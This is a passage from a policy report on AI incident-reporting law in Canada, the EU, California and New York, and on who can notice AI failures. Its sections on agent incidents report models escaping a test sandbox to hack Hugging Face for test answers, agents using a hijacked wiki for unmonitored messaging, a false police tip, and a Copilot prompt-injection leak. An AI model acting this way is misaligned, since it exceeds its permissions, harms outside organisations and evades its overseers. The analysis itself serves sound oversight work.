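In February, after the attack, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for details of its practices and the attacker's conversations. The company did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce documents. OpenAI is challenging the order in court. The province has sued the company in California, and its attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat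 history*). If OpenAI had had a standing duty to report its role in serious incidents, an authority might have had at least a basic account of the case without going to court.

### What rules followed

OpenAI first responded by changing its own policy. It promised direct contacts for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and transparency about its referrals. Solomon said the company would also apply its new standards to cases it had already flagged, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this.

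OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's current process. Software flags conversations, trained staff review them in context, and a smaller number get a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others, even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a date.

The Canadian government then introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Commission to supervise social media and chatbots. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) calls the bill's provisions on police notification a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. In the Parliament of Canada's first-reading text, those provisions would require chatbot operators to tell the commission how they handle police notification, but would not require them to notify the police. An operator would have to give the commission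 a safety plan that describes its criteria, "if any", for telling the police that a user may kill or seriously hurt somebody. It would also have to state how many times it notified the police and which forces it contacted.

A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying that it had none. The disclosure would still help the commission, which could compare companies and ask why one had contacted the police 300 times and a similar one never had. The public version would be less informative because it must leave out the circumstances of each notification.

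Two other parts of the bill could lead to stronger rules. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt somebody, the chatbot must interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans. The government may add measures for such situations by regulation, and these might include a duty to call the police. The new commission could also issue guidance on when companies should contact law enforcement, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers.

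As of 5 December 2026, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). British Columbia has separately asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act might have required a call to the police. It applies to services that host information for their users. If such a service learns of something that makes it suspect a crime threatening somebody's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities. The crime need only be likely, so this threshold is lower than OpenAI's. It is unsettled whether a private chatbot conversation counts as hosting. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, published under the same act, covers ChatGPT, so the company evidently doesn't treat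 the chatbot as wholly outside the act. American federal law generally lets companies disclose messages in a life-threatening emergency but doesn't require them to.

### Should developers have to alert the police?

The main argument for a duty to report is that a private company now decides alone which threats the police hear about. CIPPIC objects that the company faces no public accountability or enforceable consequences if it gets this wrong. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious payments, even though both involve confidential information.

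Diab thinks these comparisons fail. A doctor can examine the child, whereas a chatbot company sees only fragments of text from people who may be writing crime novels, playing games or venting. Professionals who assess threats also consider a person's history and access to weapons, which the company usually doesn't know. He expects that a legal duty would make companies report too much to protect themselves, and that people would stop discussing difficult feelings with chatbots.

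False alarms could be a serious problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose 800 of a chatbot's 800 million users are planning a serious attack. The software flags 90% of them, and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. It would produce 720 correct flags and about 80,000 false ones, so fewer than one in 100 flags would be right.

| Which cases go to the police | Real attackers | False alarms | Share that are real |
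|---|---|---|---|
| Every automated flag | 720 | 80,000 | 0.9% |
| Flags that survive human review, if reviewers dismiss 90% of false alarms | 576 | 8,000 | 7% |
| The same, if reviewers dismiss 99% of false alarms | 576 | 800 | 42% |

The last two rows assume that the reviewers also wrongly dismiss a fifth of the real attackers. The result depends mostly on the quality of the review, so a duty that began with the automated flag would be far worse than one that began after trained staff had judged a threat serious. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people had already reviewed the posts, and they disagreed about whether the threat was serious enough to refer.

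Some commentators suggest companies should send worrying cases to an independent body with trained threat assessors instead of directly to the police. Diab accepts that this could reduce excessive reporting, but objects that companies would still have to scan millions of private conversations. That objection is weaker for companies that already scan them, such as OpenAI, and stronger for those that don't, because a legal duty to scan would make the state responsible for those new searches. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages, even without a duty to call the police.

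A legal threshold might also change little. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told the Lethbridge Herald (2026) that a legal baseline would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. If so, its main benefit would be to let a regulator check whether the company had followed it. That is a stronger argument for letting a regulator see these decisions than for sending many more conversations to the police.

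### What voluntary threat reports leave out

OpenAI and some other developers publish reports about people who misused their models. In February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts belonging to romance scammers and influence operations, and others linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Some of the users had posed as a dating agency, law firms and American officials.

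These reports can include details that don't come out through removals and prosecutions, such as what an offender asked the model to do and when it refused. They can also describe failed attempts, which almost no law requires anyone to report. But the company chooses which cases to include and how much to reveal. A report about ten banned networks doesn't show how many others the company missed, and a rival that publishes nothing may have more or less misuse.

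Regular statistics would help, but OpenAI publishes them only on some subjects. It lists child-safety reports and government requests on its transparency page, including 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from ten in the previous half-year. The page does not include the number of times OpenAI itself alerted the police about possible violence.

Reuters notes that the offenders used ChatGPT with other tools, including social media accounts, so one company's report covers only part of an operation. A banned scammer can also switch to another company's chatbot or download a free model. No general law in Europe or North America requires the company that banned the scammer to warn the other company.

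## Must unauthorised actions by AI agents be reported when no serious harm follows?

American law normally requires no report when an AI agent breaks into a computer system or takes over a website, if nobody is hurt. EU law may require one, but it is unclear whether the AI Act's duties cover a model its developer has never released, and whether misbehaviour without measurable harm can count as a serious incident.

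### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model it had not released. According to Arnold and Llerena, researchers had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking in OpenAI's products and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Apparently without being told to, the models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test.

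Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. It contacted the FBI, and on 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible at least a week after the first problematic behaviour. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company found out when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

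OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July and told the EU's AI Office. It later added that the models had compromised credentials on four other platforms. It published a technical report on 26 August, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, conducted its own investigation.

In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the safeguards in its products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, but it had removed some of those safeguards from a model more capable than anything it sold. Arnold and Llerena expect more cases like this, because developers tend to use their best models internally first, sometimes with fewer restrictions. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), safety experts found that OpenAI's team had already noticed abnormal communications during tests in May and let training continue.

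### A dormant wiki and a software registry

In spring 2026, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company called it misalignment, meaning the models had behaved in ways their developer did not intend. Reuters had already established that the company's leaders knew about it weeks earlier.

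News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the European Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI did not report it. Both accounts seem to come from the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one outlet may have misunderstood which incident the spokesperson meant.

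On 11 September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security hole. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had not filed a formal report.

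This is a compliance gap if Article 55 covers what happened at RubyGems, and a coverage gap otherwise. Euractiv suggests OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since it did report the Hugging Face breach, the most serious of its known cases.

### Claude's attacks and a false tip to the police

Anthropic disclosed that, in tests during the summer, Claude had reached the internet and attacked three outside organisations. In October 2026, it also described unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites, including sending a false tip to the police in Philadelphia.

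A false tip can waste detectives' time or bring suspicion on an innocent person, but probably none of the laws on frontier models would require a report. Nobody died or was injured, so under California's SB 53 only the category for deception could apply, and that covers a model that deceives its developer, not one that deceives the police. A false tip in Pennsylvania doesn't infringe EU fundamental-rights law either.

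### The state laws, element by element

Only California's law was in force in July. The Hugging Face breach fits none of the three kinds of critical safety incident that require actual harm, even though OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense. The remaining kind is deception, and the breach would have to meet all three elements that Arnold and Llerena identify.

| Element | Reasons to think the breach met it | Reasons for doubt |
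|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every means available, and public accounts did not show that they hid it |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour | The test measured hacking skill on a set task, and OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company | The models were taking a test of hacking at the time |
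| It showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | An agent that can hack on its own can do more damage | Most improvements in a model's abilities have that effect, and this breach cost little money and injured nobody |

Arnold and Llerena think the second element is arguably met and the third is the hardest to satisfy. The third may be more arguable than they suggest. OpenAI's models escaped their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists both kinds of conduct. A regulator could argue that a model that attacks a software company in this way might also attack a power grid, where more than 50 people could die. OpenAI could reply that a single theft of test answers is far less serious than such an attack.

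Arnold and Llerena wrote within days of OpenAI's announcement, and details that emerged later bear on the first element. Küsters reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that a presentation at the Black Hat security conference in early August showed many copies of the models sharing ways to break in. Huxiu notes that OpenAI's report listed unauthorised communication as one of the models' misbehaviours. This communication would look like deception in the law's sense if the models used it to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, but probably not if it was only an efficient way to work.

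According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no breakout had clearly met the states' definition by the end of November. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI nevertheless reported the breach to California, because the reports are confidential.

Even a mandatory report might have added little. Arnold and Llerena list what the public needed to know in July: how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether anything similar had happened before, and when testing would resume. A short statement of the date and the facts could satisfy SB 53 without covering any of these points.

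One advantage of the state laws over the EU's is that developers must report critical safety incidents whether or not they have released the model. But Arnold and Llerena object that some of these laws restrict states from sharing large developers' summaries of internal risks, even though the federal government is usually better placed to act on them.

### Does Article 55 cover a model that nobody can buy?

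Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argued in October 2026 that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the EU AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. Küsters had earlier thought the breach probably fell outside the reporting rules. Much of the dispute is about the unreleased model that OpenAI says was mainly responsible.

The argument that the Act does not cover purely internal models is based on its definitions, which Huxiu sets out. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Together, these provisions suggest that a company with a purely internal model has nothing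 to report under Article 55.

There are several arguments on the other side:

- Recital 97, which helps to interpret the Act but does not bind anyone, says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.
- Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the models did attack real systems. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the Act's definition of such testing describes a planned trial and not an escape.
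- The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers incidents before release. But the Code is a way of complying with Article 55, so it can't easily extend the article to models that the Act leaves out.
- GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If it was already on the EU market, OpenAI might have had to report its role even if the research model was exempt.

The last argument may decide the Hugging Face case, but it depends on which models were in the test. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, and in March 2027 each model escapes from a test and copies the customer database of a Danish bank. The first company began selling its model in Europe in February, so it would clearly have to consider Article 55. The second uses its model only for its own research and could argue that the article never applied to it. Yet the bank suffers the same harm in both cases, and the second model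 may be more dangerous because its developer has not prepared it for release.

A company could also use its most capable model only internally for years, to write code or run experiments. Under the narrow reading, the AI Office would have no right to an incident report about any of that work. This is a strong reason for the EU to settle the question in the law itself, since a court might well accept the narrow reading because it follows the definitions closely.

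### Does misbehaviour without measurable harm start a deadline?

The Hugging Face breach fits the four harms in the Act's definition poorly. Nobody was hurt, no critical infrastructure failed, and the damage to property seems to have been limited. Fischer and Presta, citing Bastians and Herbosch's article, write that the definition arguably does not cover the attack. They add that the Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, although its guidance is not binding.

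Under the Code of Practice, OpenAI would have had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when it became aware of the incident. The week or more before OpenAI realised what its models had done would therefore not count towards the five days, even though the models' victims received no warning from the company during that time.

No reporting deadline obviously applies to the wiki incident. The Next Web points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown any measurable harm. The agents may not even have breached the site's security, since wikis usually let strangers edit them. The incident matters because the agents had found a place to exchange messages that their developer wasn't monitoring, and none of the four harms covers that.

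If a fixed deadline did apply, whether OpenAI met it depends on when it reported. The company's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before 5 September, so a report sent shortly before the public confirmation would have missed a five-day limit and possibly a 15-day one. If the incident was serious but no fixed deadline applied, OpenAI would only have had to report "without undue delay". Neither the company nor the Commission has said when OpenAI reported.

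A company that is unsure can report anyway. According to act legal, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This reduces the legal risk of reporting a doubtful case but doesn't require companies to report one.

### Who tells the victim?

None of the laws on frontier models clearly requires a developer to warn organisations whose systems its agents breach. Reports go to the AI Office or state agencies. OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies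 during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Other laws may require the victim to report. If an escaped agent read patients' files at a hospital in Utrecht, the hospital would probably have 72 hours to report a data breach under the GDPR. It could only report the breach if it noticed it, and the report might not mention AI, because an agent's login can look like anyone else's. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data, so the GDPR would not have required anyone to report them.

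The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could apply to the software that an agent breaks into. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown security hole. If this happened today, the maker of the flawed software might have to send a warning within 24 hours of learning about it. But the Act defines an exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has used, and it is debatable whether a runaway test model qualifies as such an actor. American criminal law has a similar problem. A person who did what the models did could be prosecuted, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access, and Fischer and Presta think no clearly responsible party can be identified when an AI system acts by itself.

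### What the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 August 2026, four weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began, its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had sent information requests to providers of the most advanced models. Huxiu reports that there were more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

More specific requests followed in October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported by 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article, says the AI Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. According to Uuk, the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they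 had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Some articles describe the October requests as an investigation, but as of 6 December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings.

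These cases may not settle whether the companies had to report. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, and Article 55 makes risk assessment a separate duty from reporting. In October, lawyers questioned whether the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing. The Commission would therefore face the dispute over whether the Act applies to unreleased models, whichever duty it relied on.

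The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. It can therefore obtain details by asking for them, even where companies had no clear duty to report them, but it must first know that there is something to ask about. It learned of RubyGems only because outsiders had investigated, or at least not through a formal report from OpenAI.

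### What OpenAI has promised to disclose

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, it said the industry needed standards for reporting such events and promised its own framework within weeks. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases, along with six reports about behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the framework as a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

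The Next Web had asked whether the framework would cover misalignment that does no damage. The framework is about misalignment itself, and OpenAI describes the six cases as "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Behaviour can worry a developer without hurting anyone, so this threshold is much lower than those in the state laws or the EU AI Act, and a case like the wiki could meet it. The threshold is also vague, because two employees could look at the same 300 posts a day and disagree about whether agents talking to each other is concerning or just interesting.

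The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides what qualifies and can change the rules. If it wrote the promise into its safety framework under SB 53, California could seek a penalty when OpenAI left out a case its own rules covered, even if nobody was hurt.

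## Who is in a position to notice a failure?

The people who can see the harm from an AI failure often have no duty to report it. Most reporting deadlines, including those in the European Union's AI Act, start only when a company learns of an event, so a failure that no company notices never triggers a deadline.

### One failure and five parties who might notice it

This hypothetical case is set in 2029, when most of the EU's postponed rules will apply. A software firm in Eindhoven uses a large language model developed by an American company to build a tool that summarises home-care assessments and recommends how many hours of help each person should get. The city of Groningen buys the tool, which is high-risk because it helps a public authority decide on essential support.

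In January, a social worker visits an 82-year-old woman and writes nine pages of notes. Page seven mentions that she has fallen twice while going to bed. The tool's one-page summary leaves out both falls and recommends six hours of help a week, and an official approves the recommendation. If the summary had included the falls, the woman would have got an evening visit. In May, she is alone at bedtime when she falls and breaks her hip.

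| Party | What it can observe | What it normally can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text that goes into and comes out of the model, if it runs the model itself | The city's decision and the fall |
| Application builder | The notes, the summary and the tool's settings, if its contract allows | The city's decision and the fall |
| Deployer (the city) | The notes, the summary and the decision | How the model works, whether other cities have the same problem, and the fall, unless someone mentions it |
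| User (the official) | The summary, and the full notes if he opens them | What the summary left out, if he doesn't |
| Affected person | Her six hours of help and the fall | The summary and the mistake in it |

Even the first two rows may overstate who can notice a failure. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, point out that the company running a model processes its customers' data, but those customers often expect it not to read the content. The developer may therefore hold the faulty summary without anyone there reading it.

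The evidence of the error in January is in the city's files, and the evidence of the harm in May is in a hospital's. The surgeon who repairs the hip won't ask which software the city uses, and nobody else has a reason to compare the two sets of records, so the harm isn't traced back to the error.

The woman never used the tool, so she has only a letter about six hours of help. If a chatbot had given her bad advice, she would have the conversation on her phone, and her family could show it to a lawyer. The city must tell her that it uses a high-risk system to help decide such cases, according to the Act's text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, but she can't learn from that notice that the summary was wrong.

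The broken hip would probably count as a serious incident, yet nobody has missed a reporting deadline.

Some harms go unnoticed even by the people they affect. If the tool cut every client's help by ten minutes a week, the city's residents would lose thousands of hours of care a year, but nobody would have an injury to complain about.

### What automated monitoring misses

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, compared Microsoft's internal records of generative-AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 with records of the same number of incidents from other cloud services. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents but only 13.7% of the others. Automated monitors caught the rest in both groups.

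Part of the explanation is that the services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software. But another problem will remain as the services mature. One monitor in the study raises an alarm if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. When the Groningen tool leaves out two falls, the model still returns a fluent page of text on time. No call fails, so a monitor of that kind can't detect the omission.

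Chen and colleagues note that users often report bad output themselves. Bad output, including faults in content filters, made up 14.5% of the severe incidents they studied in detail. The others were slow or failing services and failed deployments. Reports from people were also less likely to be false alarms than those from monitors (6.6% compared with 11.0%).

The 38.3% covers only incidents that somebody recorded, most of them technical faults that affected Microsoft's own customers, so it does not measure the share of harm that monitors miss. The woman in Groningen is not anyone's customer, so such records would not include her fall. The data are nearly three years old, and monitoring has probably improved since.

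The figure is compatible with the May 2026 study, in which outsiders detected 95% of incidents, because that study used public records, not a company's own files.

### Why information stops between companies

In March 2026 NIST published a report on these difficulties, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It draws on three workshops with more than 200 participants from government, companies and universities, and on a review of 87 papers.

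One recurring complaint was that information isn't passed along the chain. A developer doesn't know how people use its model unless the companies that build on it monitor that use and report back. Those companies may not know what other suppliers' software does with their data. An employer may not know which AI tools its staff use, because some prefer their personal accounts. If the Groningen official had pasted the notes into a chatbot on his own phone, the city would have no log of it.

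Participants also said they had few correct answers to compare outputs with. The city bought the tool so that staff wouldn't have to read the nine pages, but somebody has to read them to know that a summary is wrong.

The workshops didn't settle who should do the monitoring or who should fix what it finds. Participants saw little incentive for companies to report incidents, and some said that monitoring costs too much to be practical. The NIST report collects opinions and published findings, so it can't show how common each problem is, but it is good evidence that practitioners disagree about who should do this work. The EU has partly settled that question by law for high-risk systems.

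### What an investigator needs

If the woman's daughter persuaded the city to investigate, it would have at least three possible explanations to consider. The builder's software may have cut the notes off after page six. Its standing instructions may have required the model to leave out medical history. Or the model may have received everything and still produced a summary without the falls. Each would need a different repair, and the city couldn't tell from the summary alone which explanation was right.

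Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the information that would separate such explanations. They wrote about agents, but much of the list applies to simpler tools too:

- Activity logs contain the instructions, everything the model received, any reasoning it wrote out, and its output. They would show whether page seven reached the model.
- System documentation covers the exact model version, its settings and a history of changes. It would show whether the builder had switched models the week before.
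- Tool information covers the other software involved, including what the system requested, what came back and any errors. It would show whether the city's filing system had returned only part of the notes.

An investigator may also want to rerun the same notes through the same version of the model. This requires access that developers rarely give to outsiders, and the output may differ between runs. The model's written reasoning is also limited as evidence, because it doesn't always match how the model arrived at its output.

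News articles contain almost none of this information, so public databases can record that a failure happened but seldom show why. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include redacted logs and version details, and that companies keep the rest for investigators who request it.

### How privacy and open models limit the evidence

The logs may be deleted before anyone asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its rules, according to Ezell and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. If the developer in the example followed the 30-day rule, it would delete its copy of the January summary in February. The city must keep logs for at least six months, but only those it controls, and data-protection law can override even that.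 If a daughter asks in August, the developer and the city may both have lawfully deleted their logs.

There are good reasons to delete the notes. They describe how an old woman washes, what she forgets and which medicines she takes, and she would probably not want three organisations to store them for years. Removing her name may not protect her, because times and details can still identify her. Publishing only totals is safer, but totals can't explain an individual case. Rao and colleagues also cite legal obstacles, such as consent requirements for sharing logs and promises of confidentiality to business customers.

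Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where failures are more likely or more serious. For a home-care tool, the city is probably the most sensible place to keep them, since it has to hold the original notes anyway. The developer could then delete its copy early. This would work only if the city's contract gave it the complete logs, including the builder's hidden instructions.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download, make the chain harder to follow. Stein and colleagues distinguish several arrangements for running them. If a cloud company hosts the model, that company still processes the usage data. If the city runs the model on its own computers, neither the developer nor any outside host receives the data. That is better for the woman's privacy, but the developer can't learn of the failure unless the city tells it. One participant in the NIST workshops called such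 models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". However, an investigator can download the same version and test it without asking anyone's permission.

### Complaints from users and affected people

The simplest way to learn about harm is to ask the people who suffer it. The EU AI Act lets anyone who believes someone has broken its rules complain to a market surveillance authority. Stein and colleagues also mention the idea of an ombudsman who would take citizens' reports of AI harms.

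Companies have their own reporting channels, but these mostly suit users. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 leading developers and found that six explicitly described a way to report problems. A user who complains to OpenAI can include a conversation's ID, which lets the company find the logs. The woman in Groningen has no conversation to cite and may not know which company made the model.

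The main weakness of complaints, as of lawsuits, is that people must first suspect that an AI system was involved. According to research cited in the NIST report, people also stay silent if reporting is a burden or they don't know they can do it. Complaints will therefore come disproportionately from confident, well-informed people, who may not be the ones suffering most.

A city could avoid much of this problem by using the appeals it already receives. The daughter may never report an AI incident, but she might well appeal the decision to provide six hours of help. If the city checked the AI summary against the full notes in every appeal, it could find the mistake without her needing to know anything about software.

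### Duties on deployers to pass information on

The deployer is the only party in the example that holds the notes, the summary and the decision, so it is well placed to give the warnings that Article 26 will require.

Passing on small findings can matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tool leaves out something important in 20 of the 1,000 summaries Groningen produces each year, and officials check a random one in 20 summaries against the notes. They would expect to find one faulty summary a year, which would look like bad luck, and there is a 36% chance they would find none. But if 40 cities like Groningen used the tool and reported what they found, the builder would hear of about 40 cases a year and could hardly miss the pattern.

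The main weakness is that many deployers may not be ready to notice failures. Sharma, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, describes assessments of about a dozen organisations. Staff could usually name three or four AI systems, and then somebody would mention another, such as a screening tool that the personnel department was trying out. Many organisations had rules on keeping logs but couldn't show that anyone knew how to retrieve them, and often nobody answered when asked who would report a failure. This is one consultant's experience, not a survey, and consultants benefit from finding gaps. But a deployer that can't list its AI systems will struggle to monitor them.

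Article 26 also doesn't require the city to inform the developer of the underlying model. If the fault lies in the model, companies that have built other tools on it may not find out about it.

### Reporting channels for outside researchers

Researchers can find failures before anyone is hurt. In 2025 a security team showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the team reported it. Outsiders also discovered the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had occupied.

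Even in the Copilot case, the public learned what had happened but not exactly why. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the published information whether the assistant had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had distinguished them and followed the commands anyway. Without the logs and a record of the fix, outsiders can't judge whether the attack would still work with a slightly different email.

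Many developers pay for such discoveries. Sidhu and colleagues found that eight of the 11 frameworks mention bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. These schemes often concentrate on security, so they may not cover a summary that leaves out two falls. Participants in the NIST workshops were unsure where to report worrying model behaviour that was not a traditional vulnerability. Research cited in the workshop report found that no central body receives reports of serious flaws, which is a problem when one flaw affects several companies' models.

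Lack of access limits researchers most. Anyone can test a public chatbot, but the Eindhoven firm sells its tool only to cities, so a researcher can't just open an account. Governments could help by funding independent tests, giving researchers access to companies' unpublished data, and protecting them from legal threats. Even then, researchers would mostly find flaws, and somebody else would have to find the people those flaws had harmed.

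### Linked government monitoring

Stein and colleagues want governments to connect three kinds of information: which products contain which models, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Governments could start with voluntary requests and make some of them compulsory. Britain's statistics office, for example, can already require businesses to answer its surveys. In the Groningen case, an authority could compare hospital admissions among home-care clients in cities that use the tool and cities that don't.

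This approach could catch large effects that no single organisation can see, but it would probably miss the failure in Groningen. In a typical year, about 300 of every 1,000 people over 65 have a fall. If the tool's mistakes caused two more falls per 1,000 clients, the authority would need to link medical records for more than 800,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

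The proposal's main weakness is that it requires sensitive data on a large scale, and the result may still be too coarse to identify a particular failure. Stein and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem. They also warn that usage figures could reveal commercial secrets, that incident details could help criminals, and that somebody has to pay for the work.

A list of which organisations use which tool would require no medical records. If Groningen found the missing falls and told the authority, the authority could use it to ask the other 39 cities to recheck their summaries the same week.

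## Why do reporting duties stay narrow, and what would widening them cost?

AI reporting duties stay narrow partly because companies lobby against wider ones and fear that their reports will be used in court. Another reason is that wider duties create more reports to write and read. Widening the duties would cost fairly little if it affected only the few companies that train frontier models, but much more if everyone had to report every near miss with any AI system.

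### How New York narrowed its trigger

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a reporting trigger that went well beyond actual harm. According to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025), the original wording required large developers to report any critical harm, and also four other kinds of event if those events gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. In March 2026, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced this trigger with California's list.

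| Event | Text passed in June 2025 | Text since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Theft or leak of a model's weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of such harm | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Model acts on its own without a user's request | Same condition as for weights | Reportable as "loss of control", only if it leads to death or injury |
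| Safety controls fail | Same condition as for weights | Reportable only if the model deceived its developer and catastrophic risk rose |
| Somebody uses the model without permission | Same condition as for weights | Not on the list |

The new text is wider because it lowers the threshold for mass harm and covers every frontier developer. The original covered only those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power.

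For most events, though, the current text is much narrower than the original. Suppose a thief copies a frontier model's weights in March 2027 and nobody gets hurt. Under the original text, the developer would probably have had to tell New York within 72 hours, because somebody could run the model without its safeguards, but the current text doesn't require the developer to tell the state at all.

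Lobbying explains part of the change. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against the bill before it passed, according to the commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act*. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with wording almost identical to California's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that her early proposals would also have extended the deadline to 15 days, and that the changes were pushed by industry groups that had held fundraisers for her. Hochul signed the original bill that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

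The 72-hour deadline remained, but the definition matters more because most events no longer trigger the deadline. A reasonable argument for copying California was also that a company operating in both states can now train its staff on one definition. The public record doesn't show how much weight Hochul gave each reason.

### Can a trigger be narrow without waiting for harm?

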